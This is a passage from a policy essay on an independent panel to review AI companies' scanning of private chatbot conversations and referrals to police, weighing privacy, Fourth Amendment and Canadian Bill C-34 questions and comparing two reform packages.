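With a review panel, more strangers would read users' private conversations. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the panel would read about 800 referrals and 2,600 closed cases a year, or roughly one in twelve of the conversations that staff had read. Most of these conversations would belong to people whom the company had rightly left alone. Osman compares these chats to a diary, because users tend to regard them as private.

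Reviewers can work on the company's computers, see labels in place of names and keep no copies. That makes a leak less likely, but they still read private conversations. The best defence of the practice is that reviewing a sample may save a life or lead the company to call the police less often. A person whose harmless conversation is sampled gets neither benefit, and no argument would fully satisfy them.

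Review may also make monitoring look respectable. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that a government able to demand personal data will always find a reason to do so. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that regulating chatbots after Tumbler Ridge could normalise state access to private conversations without proper judicial oversight. Owen answers that companies already monitor these chats, and the public doesn't know how.

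That is a good answer for OpenAI and Anthropic, but a weaker one for companies that don't yet scan, which might start once an approved procedure exists. A panel could have the power to recommend less scanning, but doing so would reduce its members' own work. Designing a reviewer also doesn't settle whether companies should scan at all, which a legislature would have to decide separately.

Review need not delay urgent warnings, because under the design in the previous section staff call the police first and file the papers afterwards. Staff may still hesitate if they know that outsiders will read their reasons, but the panel also reviews the cases in which they stayed silent. If the company's log shows that the time between reading a message and making the call grew after reviews began, the panel should change its procedure.

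The most technical objection is that a reviewer could turn a company's monitoring into a state search under the Fourth Amendment, which could lead courts to exclude the evidence. The Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* supports this objection to some extent. Federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol in certain cases. The Court still treated those tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal barriers to testing and made plain that it wanted the results.

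A private panel that takes no government money or instructions, and has no say in what the software looks for, should be reasonably safe from legal challenge. A federal body that could order a late referral or change the threshold for referrals would not be, and no defense of such a body is adequate until a court has ruled on it. If the body lost in court, the ruling would damage prosecutions of people who really were dangerous.

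### Two packages

| | Minimum, under existing law | Fuller, with legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Several companies sign one contract with a board; outsiders nominate its members | A public body; both houses confirm members for a single term |
| Money | Companies pay three years' costs into a trust, in proportion to revenue | A compulsory levy on large companies |
| Access | Terms of service say that reviewers may read flagged chats | A right of access, with an exception in US law for reviewers |
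| Closed cases | Companies keep files for a year, and send a sample and every disputed case | A legal duty to do the same |
| Mistakes | The company corrects or withdraws its report and tells the user | Police must also correct or delete their copy, and report the outcome |
| Employees | A contract bans retaliation, against contractors too | Employees and contractors can sue over retaliation |
| Publication | Counts every six months, with anonymised findings | The same, plus findings about the police after a fixed delay |

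The minimum package has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against an American company for deceiving consumers if it publicly promised outside review and then secretly withheld cases from the board. The commission took similar action against Facebook over privacy in 2011. But a company could decline to join, or leave openly when the contract ended, and the board couldn't make the police answer its questions.

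The fuller package would need different laws in different countries. Congress could let an independent reviewer read conversations while barring prosecutors from using anything the reviewer found, which would weaken the incentive to turn the reviewer into an investigator. American users would probably still need the private board, because a statute can't remove the constitutional problem with a federal body.

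Canada is closer, since Bill C-34 already provides for a regulator with inspectors. Apart from the changes to tenure and secrecy, the most useful amendment would be to its review clause. Within three years of that clause taking effect, the minister must start a review of the Act. After consultation with the Mounted Police, the resulting report must assess how well companies' measures ensure that the police hear about dangerous users, and recommend whether to make notification compulsory. The clause does not require the report to cover how many people companies reported by mistake or what happened to them.
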